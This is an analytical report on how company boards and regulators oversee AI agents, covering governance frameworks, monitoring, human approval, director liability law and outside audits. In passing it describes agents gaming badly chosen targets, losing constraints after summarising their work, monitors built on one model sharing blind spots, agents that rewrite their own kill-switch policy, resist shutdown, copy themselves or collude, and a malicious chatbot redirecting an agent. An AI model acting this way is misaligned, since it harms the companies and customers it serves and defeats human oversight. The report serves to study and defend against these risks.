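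The number of faulty actions does not show how serious they are. Nine hundred invoices paid a day late might cost a manufacturer very little, while 900 wrongly rejected claims could cause hardship and break the law. A single transfer to a criminal could matter more than either. The calculation is a strong argument against relying on quarterly reports to detect faults, but a board can reasonably accept them for an agent that can do little damage.

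KPMG makes the same criticism of after-the-fact review but also sees a way agents could help. Companies have traditionally checked many financial records at the end of a period, whereas an agent could compare transactions with company policy as they occur. This would let a company find problems sooner, provided it had good evidence that the agent detected the right ones.

### An agent can achieve the wrong goal

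An audit of conventional software checks whether the program does what its specification requires, which helps little when the specification itself is flawed. Sharma imagines a purchasing agent that renegotiates contracts for small savings until an essential supplier collapses. The agent has done what the company asked, and its savings figures look excellent until the supplies stop.

Evans and colleagues describe an agent that is told to reduce customers' waiting times and cancels unresolved requests instead of passing them to staff. The manufacturer's invoice agent could have a similar problem. If the manufacturer scores the agent by the share of invoices paid on time, the agent can raise its score by paying an invoice that the manufacturer should dispute.

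These examples are hypothetical, and poor targets also damage companies that use no AI. A clerk under pressure to pay on time might overlook the same dispute. But another clerk might object, or ignore the target when it produces an absurd result. An agent applies one interpretation to every case and can do so thousands of times before anyone questions it.

An agent told to maximise productivity will follow whatever the company has made most measurable. The Governance Institute of Australia calls this "goal drift", although the agent's instructions may not have changed, and blames the company's priorities more than the technology. Companies often define efficiency and cost targets more precisely than commitments to fairness or good relationships, and they link the targets more closely to executives' pay.

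Technical researchers usually mean something else by the term. In *The Horizon Gap*, goal drift is a shift in an agent's objective during a long task. One cause is compaction, in which the software replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The summary keeps information that seems useful for the task but may omit a constraint that has not yet mattered.

Suppose an insurer instructs its claims agent never to reject a claim above $20,000 without a person's approval. The agent handles small claims for several days, and its summary of this work leaves out the instruction. When a large claim arrives, the agent rejects it without approval. A short test would not reveal this problem because the agent would still have its original instructions. A guardrail in the claims system that blocked the rejection would still work because it would not depend on the agent's summary.

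The two meanings call for different checks. A company can detect a lost constraint by comparing the agent's actions with its original instructions. To detect a badly chosen measure, someone has to ask whether the instructions serve the company's interests, and a high score can make that question seem unnecessary. Researchers have found that agents' objectives sometimes shift during long tasks. There is much weaker evidence that agents often damage companies by pursuing poor business targets, although the reasoning is plausible.

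### Several agents can fail together

A company normally approves each system separately and names someone to own it. This works less well when agents respond to one another. Suppose the manufacturer's stock agent predicts a shortage of a part, and its purchasing agent orders extra units to get a discount. The stock agent treats the larger order as a sign of higher demand and raises its forecast. The purchasing agent then places another order, and the invoice agent pays the bills correctly and on time.

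The warehouse, purchasing and finance managers can each show that their agent followed its instructions, but nobody is responsible for the growing pile of parts. SEEK argues in its case study that a company should therefore ask how safely each agent works with everything else, as well as how well it performs its own task. The Governance Institute of Australia notes that responsibility is harder to assign when an agent works across systems with different business owners, especially if other companies' agents are involved.

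An agent assigned to check another may not be independent of it. *The Horizon Gap* reports a theoretical model in which agents with different roles act almost identically, because their shared training influences them more than their brief role instructions do. It also reports an experiment in which three different AI monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of the same one. The experiment did not involve companies' purchasing or payment systems, but it is a reason to doubt that two agents built on the same model will catch each other's mistakes.

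The survey gives no general failure rate for groups of agents, and results from one arrangement may not apply to another. Groups can also reduce errors, as the healthcare system with several levels of checking did. Whatever the failure rate, a company that links several agents should be able to name the person who would stop the whole process. Approving each agent separately does not establish who that is.

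### How much good monitoring would catch

Supporters of existing frameworks could object that critics misrepresent how the frameworks are used. Good banks monitor their models between annual reviews, competent technology teams test software after changes, and no sensible framework stops a company from checking an agent more than once a year. This is a fair description of good practice, but some companies don't follow it. ASIC, for example, found a lender running a default model without monitoring it.

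Monitoring can catch many changes to an approved agent. A company can run a fixed set of test requests regularly, including after known updates. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the agent's type of response changes between versions, such as from referring a case to a person to acting on it. Staff can then inspect the changed responses, some of which may be improvements. The measure misses cases where the agent still gives an answer but the answer has become wrong, so the company needs to check accuracy separately.

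Frequent monitoring also solves most of the problem of reporting delay, because managers can stop an agent without waiting for a board meeting. It can reveal accumulated errors too, if the company measures whether whole tasks end correctly. These measures don't require a new theory of governance. Evans and colleagues consider frameworks based on fixed rules and predictable behaviour inadequate for agents, but they propose extending the company's existing risk, cyber security, purchasing and data frameworks.

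However, parts of this extension are difficult. Chishti and colleagues explain that software teams already use automatic checks to decide whether to release an update, but a model's provider does not supply a precise specification of how the model should behave. The customer has to write one, and must also decide how many test runs are enough and how much variation to accept. Limits that are too strict will cause constant false alarms for staff, while limits that are too loose may let a serious fault through.

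Monitoring is weaker against a rare, irreversible sequence of actions that nobody thought to test, because it may record the actions too late to prevent the loss. Conventional security teams already know how to limit an agent's permissions, which can reduce what it is able to do. But these limits cannot remove every dangerous combination of actions without also making the agent much less useful.

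Even excellent monitoring could miss a badly chosen goal, because the reports would show the agent succeeding by the company's own measure. It could also miss interactions between agents that nobody is responsible for, if each manager monitored only one agent. Companies have experience with both problems, but from managing people. Compensation committees ask whether a bonus scheme will reward the wrong behaviour, and executives decide who is in charge when several departments work on one process. Frameworks for fixed software rarely address either issue, since a program that calculates interest has no target to pursue and little effect on how other programs behave.

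## Oversight frameworks written for agents

Since October 2025, governments, researchers and business groups have published several frameworks for AI agents. Most of the components, such as written limits on authority, access controls and audits, come from ordinary management and computer security. The main difference from a static oversight framework is that a company applies these components to each agent separately and reviews them whenever the agent changes.

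Singapore's framework is among the most detailed. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the IMDA revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. The framework is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, companies remain legally accountable for their agents. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) is also optional. It is written for government agencies in New South Wales and consists mainly of checklists that a company could adapt.

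The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, reported that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within one to three years, but most organisations were unsure how to govern them. The report advised organisations to introduce an agent as rigorously as they would a new employee, giving it a defined role, safeguards and supervision.

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. The profile extends a voluntary framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and covers dangers such as agents that undermine oversight, copy themselves or collude. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) calls the profile a significant departure from frameworks for static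 AI models. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects that it keeps the existing architecture for governing a single model.

### Authority, owners and identities

A delegation of authority sets out what an agent may decide. Digital NSW recommends dividing an agent's possible actions into those it may take alone, those that need a person's approval and those that only people may take. The manufacturer's invoice agent might be allowed to pay matched invoices up to $10,000 alone, need approval for larger ones, and be barred from changing a supplier's bank details. Digital NSW adds that the agent must not be able to change these limits.

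Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company and one of the IMDA's case studies, uses secure hardware to enforce limits on the authority it delegates to its payroll agent. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues a digital credential listing the employee records the agent may use, the expense limits and the most the agent may transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. The hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. If base salaries came to $1 million and the margin was 5%, the hardware would block any transfer above $1.05 million. This limit cannot by itself detect an error within the total, such as overpaying one employee and underpaying another.

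The World Economic Forum proposed a more general version in a follow-up playbook, *AI Agents in Action* (2026). Its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile turns company policy into a mandate for each deployed agent. The profile combines the agent's delegated authority, design and supervision arrangements, so a manager would not have to search three sets of documents to learn what the agent may do.

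Each agent also needs an owner. Digital NSW would choose an owner from the business side if the agent automates a business process, and from IT if it automates infrastructure. When several agents work together, a separate system owner oversees the whole workflow. At the manufacturer described in the previous section, the system owner would be the person to stop the stock and purchasing agents that kept increasing each other's orders.

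Digital NSW suggests a default limit of three to five agents per owner. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in the IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents, so it would need six to nine owners under that limit. Digital NSW gives no evidence for the limit. One person could probably supervise ten agents that only read data more easily than three that make payments.

A unique identity lets the company trace each action to one agent. If several agents share the finance department's account, a log may show that the account paid an invoice without showing which agent did it or on whose behalf. The IMDA recommends issuing identities from a central register, which also helps a company find agents it no longer needs. It acknowledges that today's identity systems are mostly designed for one individual per account and work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates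 other agents.

The IMDA would let a company link an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Digital NSW requires a named owner but says only that a unique identity is ideal. Requiring both a unique identity and a named owner would be better for a board, because directors cannot question a department or a supervising agent about a mistake.

### Permissions and levels of autonomy

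Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs. The IMDA prefers that companies enforce this in the surrounding software, by making forbidden tools unavailable instead of telling the agent not to use them. Permissions should expire after a set time or when a task is finished, and employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

A company can test whether these limits hold. The property developer City Developments Limited had an outside consultancy, Knovel Engineering, check whether staff could use an internal agent to obtain data they weren't authorised to see. Knovel tested seven user accounts against four areas of the business. It began conversations with permitted questions and gradually moved to forbidden ones, such as asking about a hotel's revenue from an account with access only to property data. It then compared the answers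 with those given to authorised users. This is a harder test than asking for the data outright, since an agent that refuses a direct request may still reveal the answer indirectly.

The frameworks also match an agent's autonomy to the risk. The IMDA considers how likely a mistake is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on factors such as the complexity of the task, and the harm depends on factors such as sensitive data and irreversible actions. Evans and colleagues suggest that boards ask for a classification covering an agent's function, predictability, operating environment, scope and autonomy.

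Dayos, an automation company, scored its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Type of request | Share of requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests and status questions | 60% | Act alone, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| Harder faults, such as failed connections between systems | 30% | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
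| Security changes and releases of new software | 10% | Nothing |

This is easy to understand, but it depends on judging reversibility correctly. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible. But an employee wrongly given access to salary records could copy them before the next audit, and removing the access would not undo the copying.

The drug company MSD sorts its AI agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light review, while those at higher levels need architectural review and, where appropriate, testing. Before allowing the highest levels of autonomy, MSD wants software that automatically enforces its policies as agents run. It was still building this software when the IMDA published the case study.

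Matching autonomy to risk is difficult because the features that make an agent useful often also make it risky. Digital NSW uses a screening checklist that favours an agent when a task involves many steps, unpredictable paths, changing data and little human intervention. The IMDA lists complexity, autonomy and exposure to external systems as reasons to expect more errors. A company that chose tasks using only Digital NSW's checklist would tend to give agents the work that is hardest to supervise.

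### Release, monitoring and reassessment

Staged release limits the damage an agent can do while a company learns how it behaves. Digital NSW recommends starting with a low-risk pilot, minimal autonomy and a person closely involved, then requiring senior approval before full use. The pilot should have a measure of success and criteria for ending it. The pilot's results apply only to the conditions it covered, so an agency should update its risk assessment before giving the agent more users or wider access.

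GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released two AI coding assistants in October 2025. At first only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech used this period to prepare central logging and a safer way to connect approved tools. It then began extending access to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. A company could do the same with a claims agent by starting with small claims for lost luggage and adding storm damage claims later.

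Logs record what an agent does once it is in use. Digital NSW wants staff to be able to export a record of the inputs, actions, outputs and times if someone challenges a decision. The IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day generates 180,000 entries in a 90-day quarter, which is more than people can read, so the company also needs alerts for events such as repeated attempts to use a forbidden tool. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one should pause the agent until someone investigates.

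Reassessment triggers tell a company when to look at its approval again. The IMDA groups them into four kinds:

- technical changes, such as a new model or tool;
- changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a new type of customer;
- unusual behaviour or declining performance;
- new legal requirements.

A company using this list would probably have reassessed the invoice agent after each change described in the previous section, provided it knew about the change. It would know about a vendor's unannounced update only if its own tests detected a difference.

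The IMDA would apply a lighter review to minor changes, such as refined instructions, than to a new model or greater autonomy. That is sensible if guardrails outside the instructions also enforce the agent's constraints. If a payment limit exists only in the instructions, someone who shortens them could delete the limit in what looks like a minor edit.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

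Evans and colleagues say a company should be able to stop an agent immediately, without a technical specialist, and should test its ability to do so like any other plan for keeping the business running. Digital NSW recommends testing manual takeover and rollback under realistic conditions before an agent is fully deployed. Rollback means returning systems to an earlier state, such as by restoring supplier records that an agent has corrupted.

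The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a standard for Australian federal agencies, warns that agents may keep their access and continue to act if an agency does not retire them properly. A complete shutdown therefore includes stopping the agent, cancelling its passwords and permissions, and securing its logs.

Rollback cannot undo every effect of an agent's decision. An insurer can restore a claim to "undecided", but by then the customer may have received a rejection letter and spent a month in a damaged house. Manual takeover also requires people who can still do the work. The IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level tasks, which could leave nobody able to run an important process when the agent fails. An insurer that plans to return claims to its staff should occasionally check that they can handle them.

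### Checks by people outside the team

The team that builds an agent may overlook its weaknesses. In another IMDA case study, a group at PwC Singapore called the AI Factory built an application that drafts reports, and the same group monitors the application and manages its updates. A separate technology risk team advises on controls, and specialists check each draft. These checks are useful, but the IMDA does not describe an independent test of the AI Factory's monitoring.

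Digital NSW lists scheduled audits among an owner's responsibilities. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* also describes independent oversight of some systems by an AI Review Committee.

Private standards may also help companies that have no such committee. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, an article in a security newsletter, describes a standard that requires agents to have safeguards an outside assessor can test. One requirement concerns data leaking between customers of the same cloud service. Auditors use SOC 2, a common security standard for service providers, to check whether a provider separates customers' data in its infrastructure. According to Resilient Cyber, SOC 2 does not cover leaks while an agent is reasoning with that data.

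### What the board decides

The IMDA's framework does little to separate the board's work from management's. It groups directors with chief executives and department heads as "key decision makers", who set goals, permitted uses and the overall approach to governance. Digital NSW writes for government agencies and refers only to senior approval.

Evans and colleagues make a clearer division. The board agrees "bright lines", meaning limits on what agents must never do independently, and management builds the controls that enforce them. If the same division applied to every component, it would look roughly like this:

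| Component | Board decides | Management runs | Evidence for the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation of authority | What no agent may do alone | Written limits for each agent | Breaches and exceptions |
| Owners and identities | Which executive answers for agents | Register of agents and owners | Agents found without an owner |
| Least privilege | Which data and systems are off limits | Access controls and tests | Failed tests not yet fixed |
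| Levels of autonomy | Risk appetite at each level | Classification of agents | Agents moved to a higher level |
| Staged release | Which releases need its approval | Pilots and wider release | Results against criteria set beforehand |
| Logging | Which incidents it must hear about at once | Logs, alerts and investigations | Serious incidents and time to detect them |
| Reassessment triggers | Which changes must return to it | Reviews after changes | Changes that nobody reviewed in time |
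| Shut-off and rollback | How much disruption is acceptable | Drills and manual takeover | Results of the latest drill |
| Independent assurance | What auditors should examine | Repairs after an audit | Findings directly from the auditors |

The board could approve the rule that no agent may make the final decision to reject a claim above $20,000, and leave the head of claims to apply it. Directors would not need to approve every agent, but they would see any breaches of the rule and any requests to relax it.

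Some of this evidence is more informative than the rest. A report that every agent has an owner shows only that someone has filled in a register. The board would learn much more about what would happen in a real failure from a report that a manager stopped the claims agent in four minutes during a drill, but that staff needed two days to clear the resulting backlog.

### When a person must approve

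The frameworks all recommend that people control the most serious actions, but they differ on which actions those are. The IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve almost everything the invoice agent does. Elsewhere the IMDA describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need approval, so a company still has to choose its own threshold.

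Digital NSW also wants owners to specify which actions need approval. But its comparison of technologies calls approval checkpoints "optional" for autonomous agents, with the owner watching for anomalies instead. Evans and colleagues would leave some matters entirely to people, such as decisions with significant legal consequences and actions affecting vulnerable people.

These approaches could lead to different results for an insurer's claims agent. Under Evans and colleagues' approach, the board might prohibit the agent from rejecting any claim on its own. Under the IMDA's advice, the insurer would probably require approval for large or unusual rejections. Under Digital NSW's, the owner might rely on monitoring once the pilot had gone well. Monitoring could be reasonable for a $50 luggage claim that a customer can easily appeal, but it would be a poor choice for a claim from a family waiting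 to repair a roof.

The wording of an approval also matters, because one click may authorise many later actions. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session by default. Permission to run a command can be permanent for a particular project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, the software can prompt the user for approval again. A board told that people "approve" an agent's actions should therefore find out whether people approve each action or a whole class of actions.

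Requiring people to approve more of an agent's actions does not always make it safer. GovTech let some users run their coding agents in a restricted environment without approving every command, partly to reduce the mental load on approvers. The IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since reviewers who almost never object may not be checking. It also advises blocking an action by default when no reviewer is available.

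### Agents from other companies

An agent bought from one vendor may run on another company's model and connect to tools from several others. The IMDA says the company deploying the agent remains accountable for its actions, and advises the company to set out each party's obligations in the contract. Evans and colleagues suggest that the contract give the company the right to audit the vendor and be notified of changes, and that it include clear terms on liability.

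These terms mainly determine what the company can learn from the vendor and whether it can recover its losses. They do not stop the agent from causing harm. If a vendor cannot provide adequate logs or access controls, the IMDA suggests using a different product, building one in-house or keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

Digital NSW says less about dividing responsibility with vendors. It advises agencies to check that a vendor's product fits their values and risk controls, and to monitor changes to the model. It defines an agent owner as the person responsible for the agent's actions, outputs and compliance, and does not distinguish between agents an agency builds and those it buys. This gives the public someone to approach, but the owner may have little influence over a large software company.

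MSD deals with the problem by containing vendors' agents. By default, an agent built into a vendor's product can work only inside that vendor's own system. For example, an agent in the human resources software could summarise employee records but could not send them to the finance system. MSD gives up some automation so that it doesn't have to test every combination of systems. This approach would help a company whose vendor refuses better contract terms.

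### Evidence that the frameworks work

Neither the IMDA nor Digital NSW reports whether organisations that follow its advice have fewer or smaller failures. The IMDA's case studies come from the companies themselves and give no failure rates. Dayos reports that its agent saved $121,000 a year in licensing costs, and the compliance company Cyber Sierra says its agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. These savings show why companies want agents but are not evidence that the controls prevented harm.

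The evidence is better for some individual components. If software blocks an agent's access to a payment tool, the agent cannot use it, and showing this does not require a long study. It is much harder to know whether naming an owner for an agent or reviewing it after each change prevents many failures, because the result depends on how well people do the work.

There is some direct support for realistic testing before release. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. In one test, agents helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases they included personal details that the application did not need. In another, a malicious chatbot sometimes persuaded an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. Because this was a controlled trial, the testers could correct these faults before wider use, but the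 trial does not show how many faults they missed.

Comparing adopters with other companies could easily mislead, because companies with better monitoring find more of their failures. Suppose one company's agents make 40 serious errors and it finds 30 of them in its logs, while another's make 60 and its staff notice only five. The first company has fewer failures but reports six times as many. Researchers would need to count reported incidents and also independently examine a sample of each company's transactions.

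Cost is a reasonable objection in the meantime. Digital NSW gives each agent owner 15 continuing responsibilities, and lists 17 things to consider before a pilot and 13 more before full use. That much work may be justified for an agent that decides insurance claims but excessive for one that finds meeting rooms. The Governance Institute of Australia cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, partly because of rising costs. Gartner also gives inadequate risk controls as a reason, so the forecast is not clear evidence for lighter governance.

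According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, New South Wales replaced its self-assessments for AI in general with a process that could take less than half an hour instead of days. The new process automatically sets the level of oversight according to risk. This could leave staff more time for the riskiest systems, but only if they enter accurate answers. If someone classified a claims agent as a simple document tool, the process would assign it the wrong level of oversight.

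Critics also worry that some controls would fail in practice. An article from Stanford Law School argues that the Berkeley profile identifies real risks and then proposes controls that work only if those risks don't occur. The article's title refers to one example: a kill switch is useless if the agent can rewrite the policy that determines when to use it. Digital NSW's advice to lock an agent's limits partly addresses this problem. Terminal 3 goes further by checking the agent's actions on separate hardware that the agent can't reach. Testers can check a company's own controls for this weakness by instructing an agent to change its limits or avoid a shutdown, then seeing whether the surrounding systems stop it.

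## The case that boards cannot carry this oversight alone

The frameworks written for agents mostly leave a company to check itself. Managers set an agent's limits, collect the evidence about its work and write the papers that directors read. According to the third position on AI oversight, such internal checks are too weak even when the managers are honest and the framework is good, so someone outside the company has to check as well.

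The simplest argument is that directors have too little time. If an audit committee met 8.1 times a year, the S&P 500 average, and spent half an hour on AI at each meeting, it would spend about four hours a year on the subject. A single agent that takes 2,000 actions a day takes 730,000 in that year. The directors can only read a summary of those actions, so they depend on whoever wrote it. The summary of KPMG's report that Star's directors received left out the serious weaknesses KPMG had found.

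Directors have always relied on summaries and are not expected to verify every figure. But the law also requires an outside audit of a listed company's accounts, partly because shareholders cannot check management's figures themselves. Supporters of outside checks want something similar for AI, which many directors understand less well than accounts.

Few people make the full argument that boards cannot oversee AI agents alone. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that a company's own software can restrict what an agent can access but cannot establish whose legal authority it acts under. They also believe that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval and that directors often don't know, though they present this as their understanding, not as a survey result.

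In their view, ignorance would not excuse the directors, who must take reasonable steps to learn about the company's affairs. An agent's unpredictability would not excuse them either, because published incidents have made that kind of harm foreseeable. They conclude that a responsible director could not approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. They propose a register of agents that no single company controls.

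### Whether lawsuits change how boards behave

Fear of lawsuits may not be enough to make directors supervise AI carefully, which strengthens the case for outside checks. Under the Caremark test, Delaware directors are liable only for bad faith, and several researchers doubt that this threatens them much. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, calls the supposed revolution in oversight duties "more rhetoric than reality" because Delaware courts rarely impose liability. Fiegenbaum, in *Caremark's Politics*, considers the original 1996 duty "effectively toothless". Chancellor Allen had placed it within the duty of care, where exculpation clauses protect directors.

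Directors who settle may also pay little or nothing themselves. Meta's shareholders claimed $8 billion (Shiman, CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026), so the $190 million settlement was about 2.4% of their claim. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers have funded settlements of oversight claims at many other companies.

A director's expected financial loss from a shareholder suit is roughly the chance of being sued, times the chance that the suit succeeds or settles, times the amount paid, times the share the director pays personally. If an insurer pays everything, the director loses no money however often shareholders sue. The director can still lose time and reputation, especially if the suit makes embarrassing board papers public.

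Another weakness is that poor reporting to the board can protect directors from some claims, even as it exposes them to others. In the Teligent case, Mondaq reports that the judge allowed the claim that the board had no adequate reporting system, and held that letting management decide whether and when to report is not enough. But she dismissed the claim that the same directors had ignored red flags, because they had apparently not been told how serious the regulator's warnings were.

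Other failures fall outside the doctrine. *Splitting Caremark's Atom* argues that Delaware uses a single oversight duty both to protect investors and to make companies obey public law, and that the duty does neither well. Even a catastrophic failure to monitor business risk generally goes unpunished. The article proposes replacing the single duty with two.

In Clem v. Skinner (2024), shareholders sued the directors of Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain that had dispensed at least a full box of five insulin pens at a time, even when a prescription called for fewer. Government investigators began asking about this in 2016, and Walgreens later settled a whistleblower's case and changed its practice. According to Hogan Lovells' *Clem v. Skinner*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the board and its audit committee had regularly discussed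 legal compliance. She held that an investigation is not in itself a red flag, and that knowing of lawbreaking in one part of a large business does not put directors on notice of a different problem elsewhere.

Will then criticised oversight suits in general. NACD, a membership body for American directors, quotes her as writing that they "have proliferated" and that most are "[f]ueled by hindsight bias". She thought they could weaken the business judgment rule and that they drain money from the companies they are supposed to help. Shapira's *Special Litigation Committees in Caremark Cases* (2024) observes that virtually every corporate fiasco now leads to an oversight suit. The suits also cover a wider range of subjects. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery allowed a claim based on sexual misconduct, which Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) calls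 a rare basis for such a case.

Shiman and Will can both be right. If shareholders bring 100 oversight suits and judges dismiss 95, all 100 companies have to pay lawyers, but very few directors face a real prospect of liability. Lawsuits are also slow. The Blue Bell directors went to trial in 2026 over a 2015 outbreak, and a company that uses AI agents might replace the underlying model many times in 11 years.

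The doctrine still has some effect. Shiman himself says that the apparent duty has "reshaped boardroom practices", even though courts seldom enforce it. Directors who overestimate their legal risk may set up a committee and ask for regular reports, which is what the doctrine is meant to achieve. Fear of a suit probably does less to improve those reports, because a court will ask whether the directors made an honest effort, not whether they understood the agent.

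The standard could also change. Fiegenbaum draws on the legal scholar Mark Roe's theory that Delaware courts appear tougher when public anger might otherwise lead Congress to intervene. A serious AI failure could create that pressure. Competition from other states pushes Delaware toward leniency. In Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, the lawyer Frank Favia says that a board-friendly ruling could give Delaware's court an edge over Nevada and Texas.

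Outside checks might also make private lawsuits more effective. *Federalizing Caremark* (2022) proposes that shareholders use the findings of federal agencies as evidence that directors failed in their oversight. A regulator's finding that a bank's agent had closed cases that should have been reported would be much clearer evidence than a line in management's quarterly report. Shareholders would still have to show that directors knew of the finding and did nothing.

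### Audits of AI developers in Illinois

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced kind of AI. The requirement, in Senate Bill 315, applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

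The developer first writes and publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

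Illinois's frontier AI safety law will require developers that meet its threshold to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet the threshold, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls for compliance. The law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

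With the audit, directors don't have to rely only on managers' word that the company followed its framework. The audit is less useful for judging whether the framework was any good. A developer that promised to run five tests before each release and ran all five could pass that part of the audit even if a sixth test would have found a serious danger. The board still has to ask whether the developer has chosen the right tests.

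The law also requires a large developer to keep an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns, give monthly updates to any employee who reports a concern, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. These summaries could alert directors to a problem that a manager had kept out of the board papers, if the people who write them do not soften the complaint.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it expressly rules out private lawsuits. A Delaware shareholder could probably still cite a damaging audit report in an oversight claim, since that claim would rest on the directors' duties rather than the Illinois law. The audit might therefore increase directors' legal risk by making it harder for them to say that nobody had clearly warned them.

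DLA Piper (2026) finds the Illinois, California and New York laws very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits. A separate California proposal, Assembly Bill 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Such a register would help a company find an auditor and check for complaints, but it would not require developers to commission audits or guarantee that enrolled auditors were competent.

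States can also go to court. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The allegations are unproven. Blycha and colleagues describe the case as a test of whether AI providers' safeguards are adequate.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

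- Technical controls monitor models during training and deployment, and are supposed to stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

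The committee is the most relevant part for directors, because it would hear from the outside auditor as well as from management. It would also give the board more work, because directors on the committee would have to judge whether a repair was adequate, which may be as technically difficult as finding the fault.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the approach as "light". The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could hire a large team with access to its unreleased models and another could buy a short review of its paperwork, yet both could claim to have met the commitment. The companies have agreed to meet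 regularly to establish standards, which might narrow the difference.

The companies have since agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates fall about a year before the Illinois audits begin. But the accord sets no penalty for missing them, though a company that did would face embarrassment and political pressure.

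The accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) refers to an outside "auditor or evaluator". That wording would allow, but does not require, an embedded evaluator who works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and staff. An annual auditor might discover in December that a safeguard had failed in March, whereas an embedded evaluator could notice the failure within days and report it to the board committee. The evaluator would need a contractual right to keep that access and to report to the committee, because the developer could otherwise withdraw access after an unwelcome report. Evaluators who work closely with a team for years may also begin to share its assumptions.

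### Audits can make directors less attentive

A favourable audit can lead directors to stop asking questions. The reassuring reviews of 2016 and 2017 helped Star's directors show in court that they had been entitled to trust management, but the casino's controls were still unsound.

The same could happen with AI. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on experts, so a clean audit of an AI agent would give them a stronger legal defence and some reassurance. If directors see the audit mainly as legal protection, they may prefer a narrow one that is unlikely to find problems. A company also normally chooses and pays its auditor, which can discourage the auditor from challenging it.

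This is a good reason for directors to control the audit more closely, but a weak reason to have none. Without an audit, Star's directors would still have depended on management and would have been less likely to discover a problem. A board committee can reduce the danger by choosing the auditor itself, meeting the auditor without managers present and finding out what the audit excluded. If the auditor examined only an agent's access controls, for example, directors will learn nothing from the audit about how good the agent's decisions are.

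### Companies that only use agents

The Illinois law and the accord apply to companies that develop advanced models, but most companies buy an agent or build one on somebody else's model. An insurer that uses an agent to decide claims would face no audit under the Illinois law and would not be a party to the accord, even if the agent decided thousands of claims a month.

An audit of the model's developer would help the insurer's board, which could read the published report and ask whether the developer had weak controls over dangerous capabilities. But a model that passed every catastrophic-risk test could still misread the storm-damage clause in a home insurance policy. The auditor also would not normally examine the agent's instructions, its connection to the claims system or the rules for when a person must review a rejection, all of which the insurer set up.

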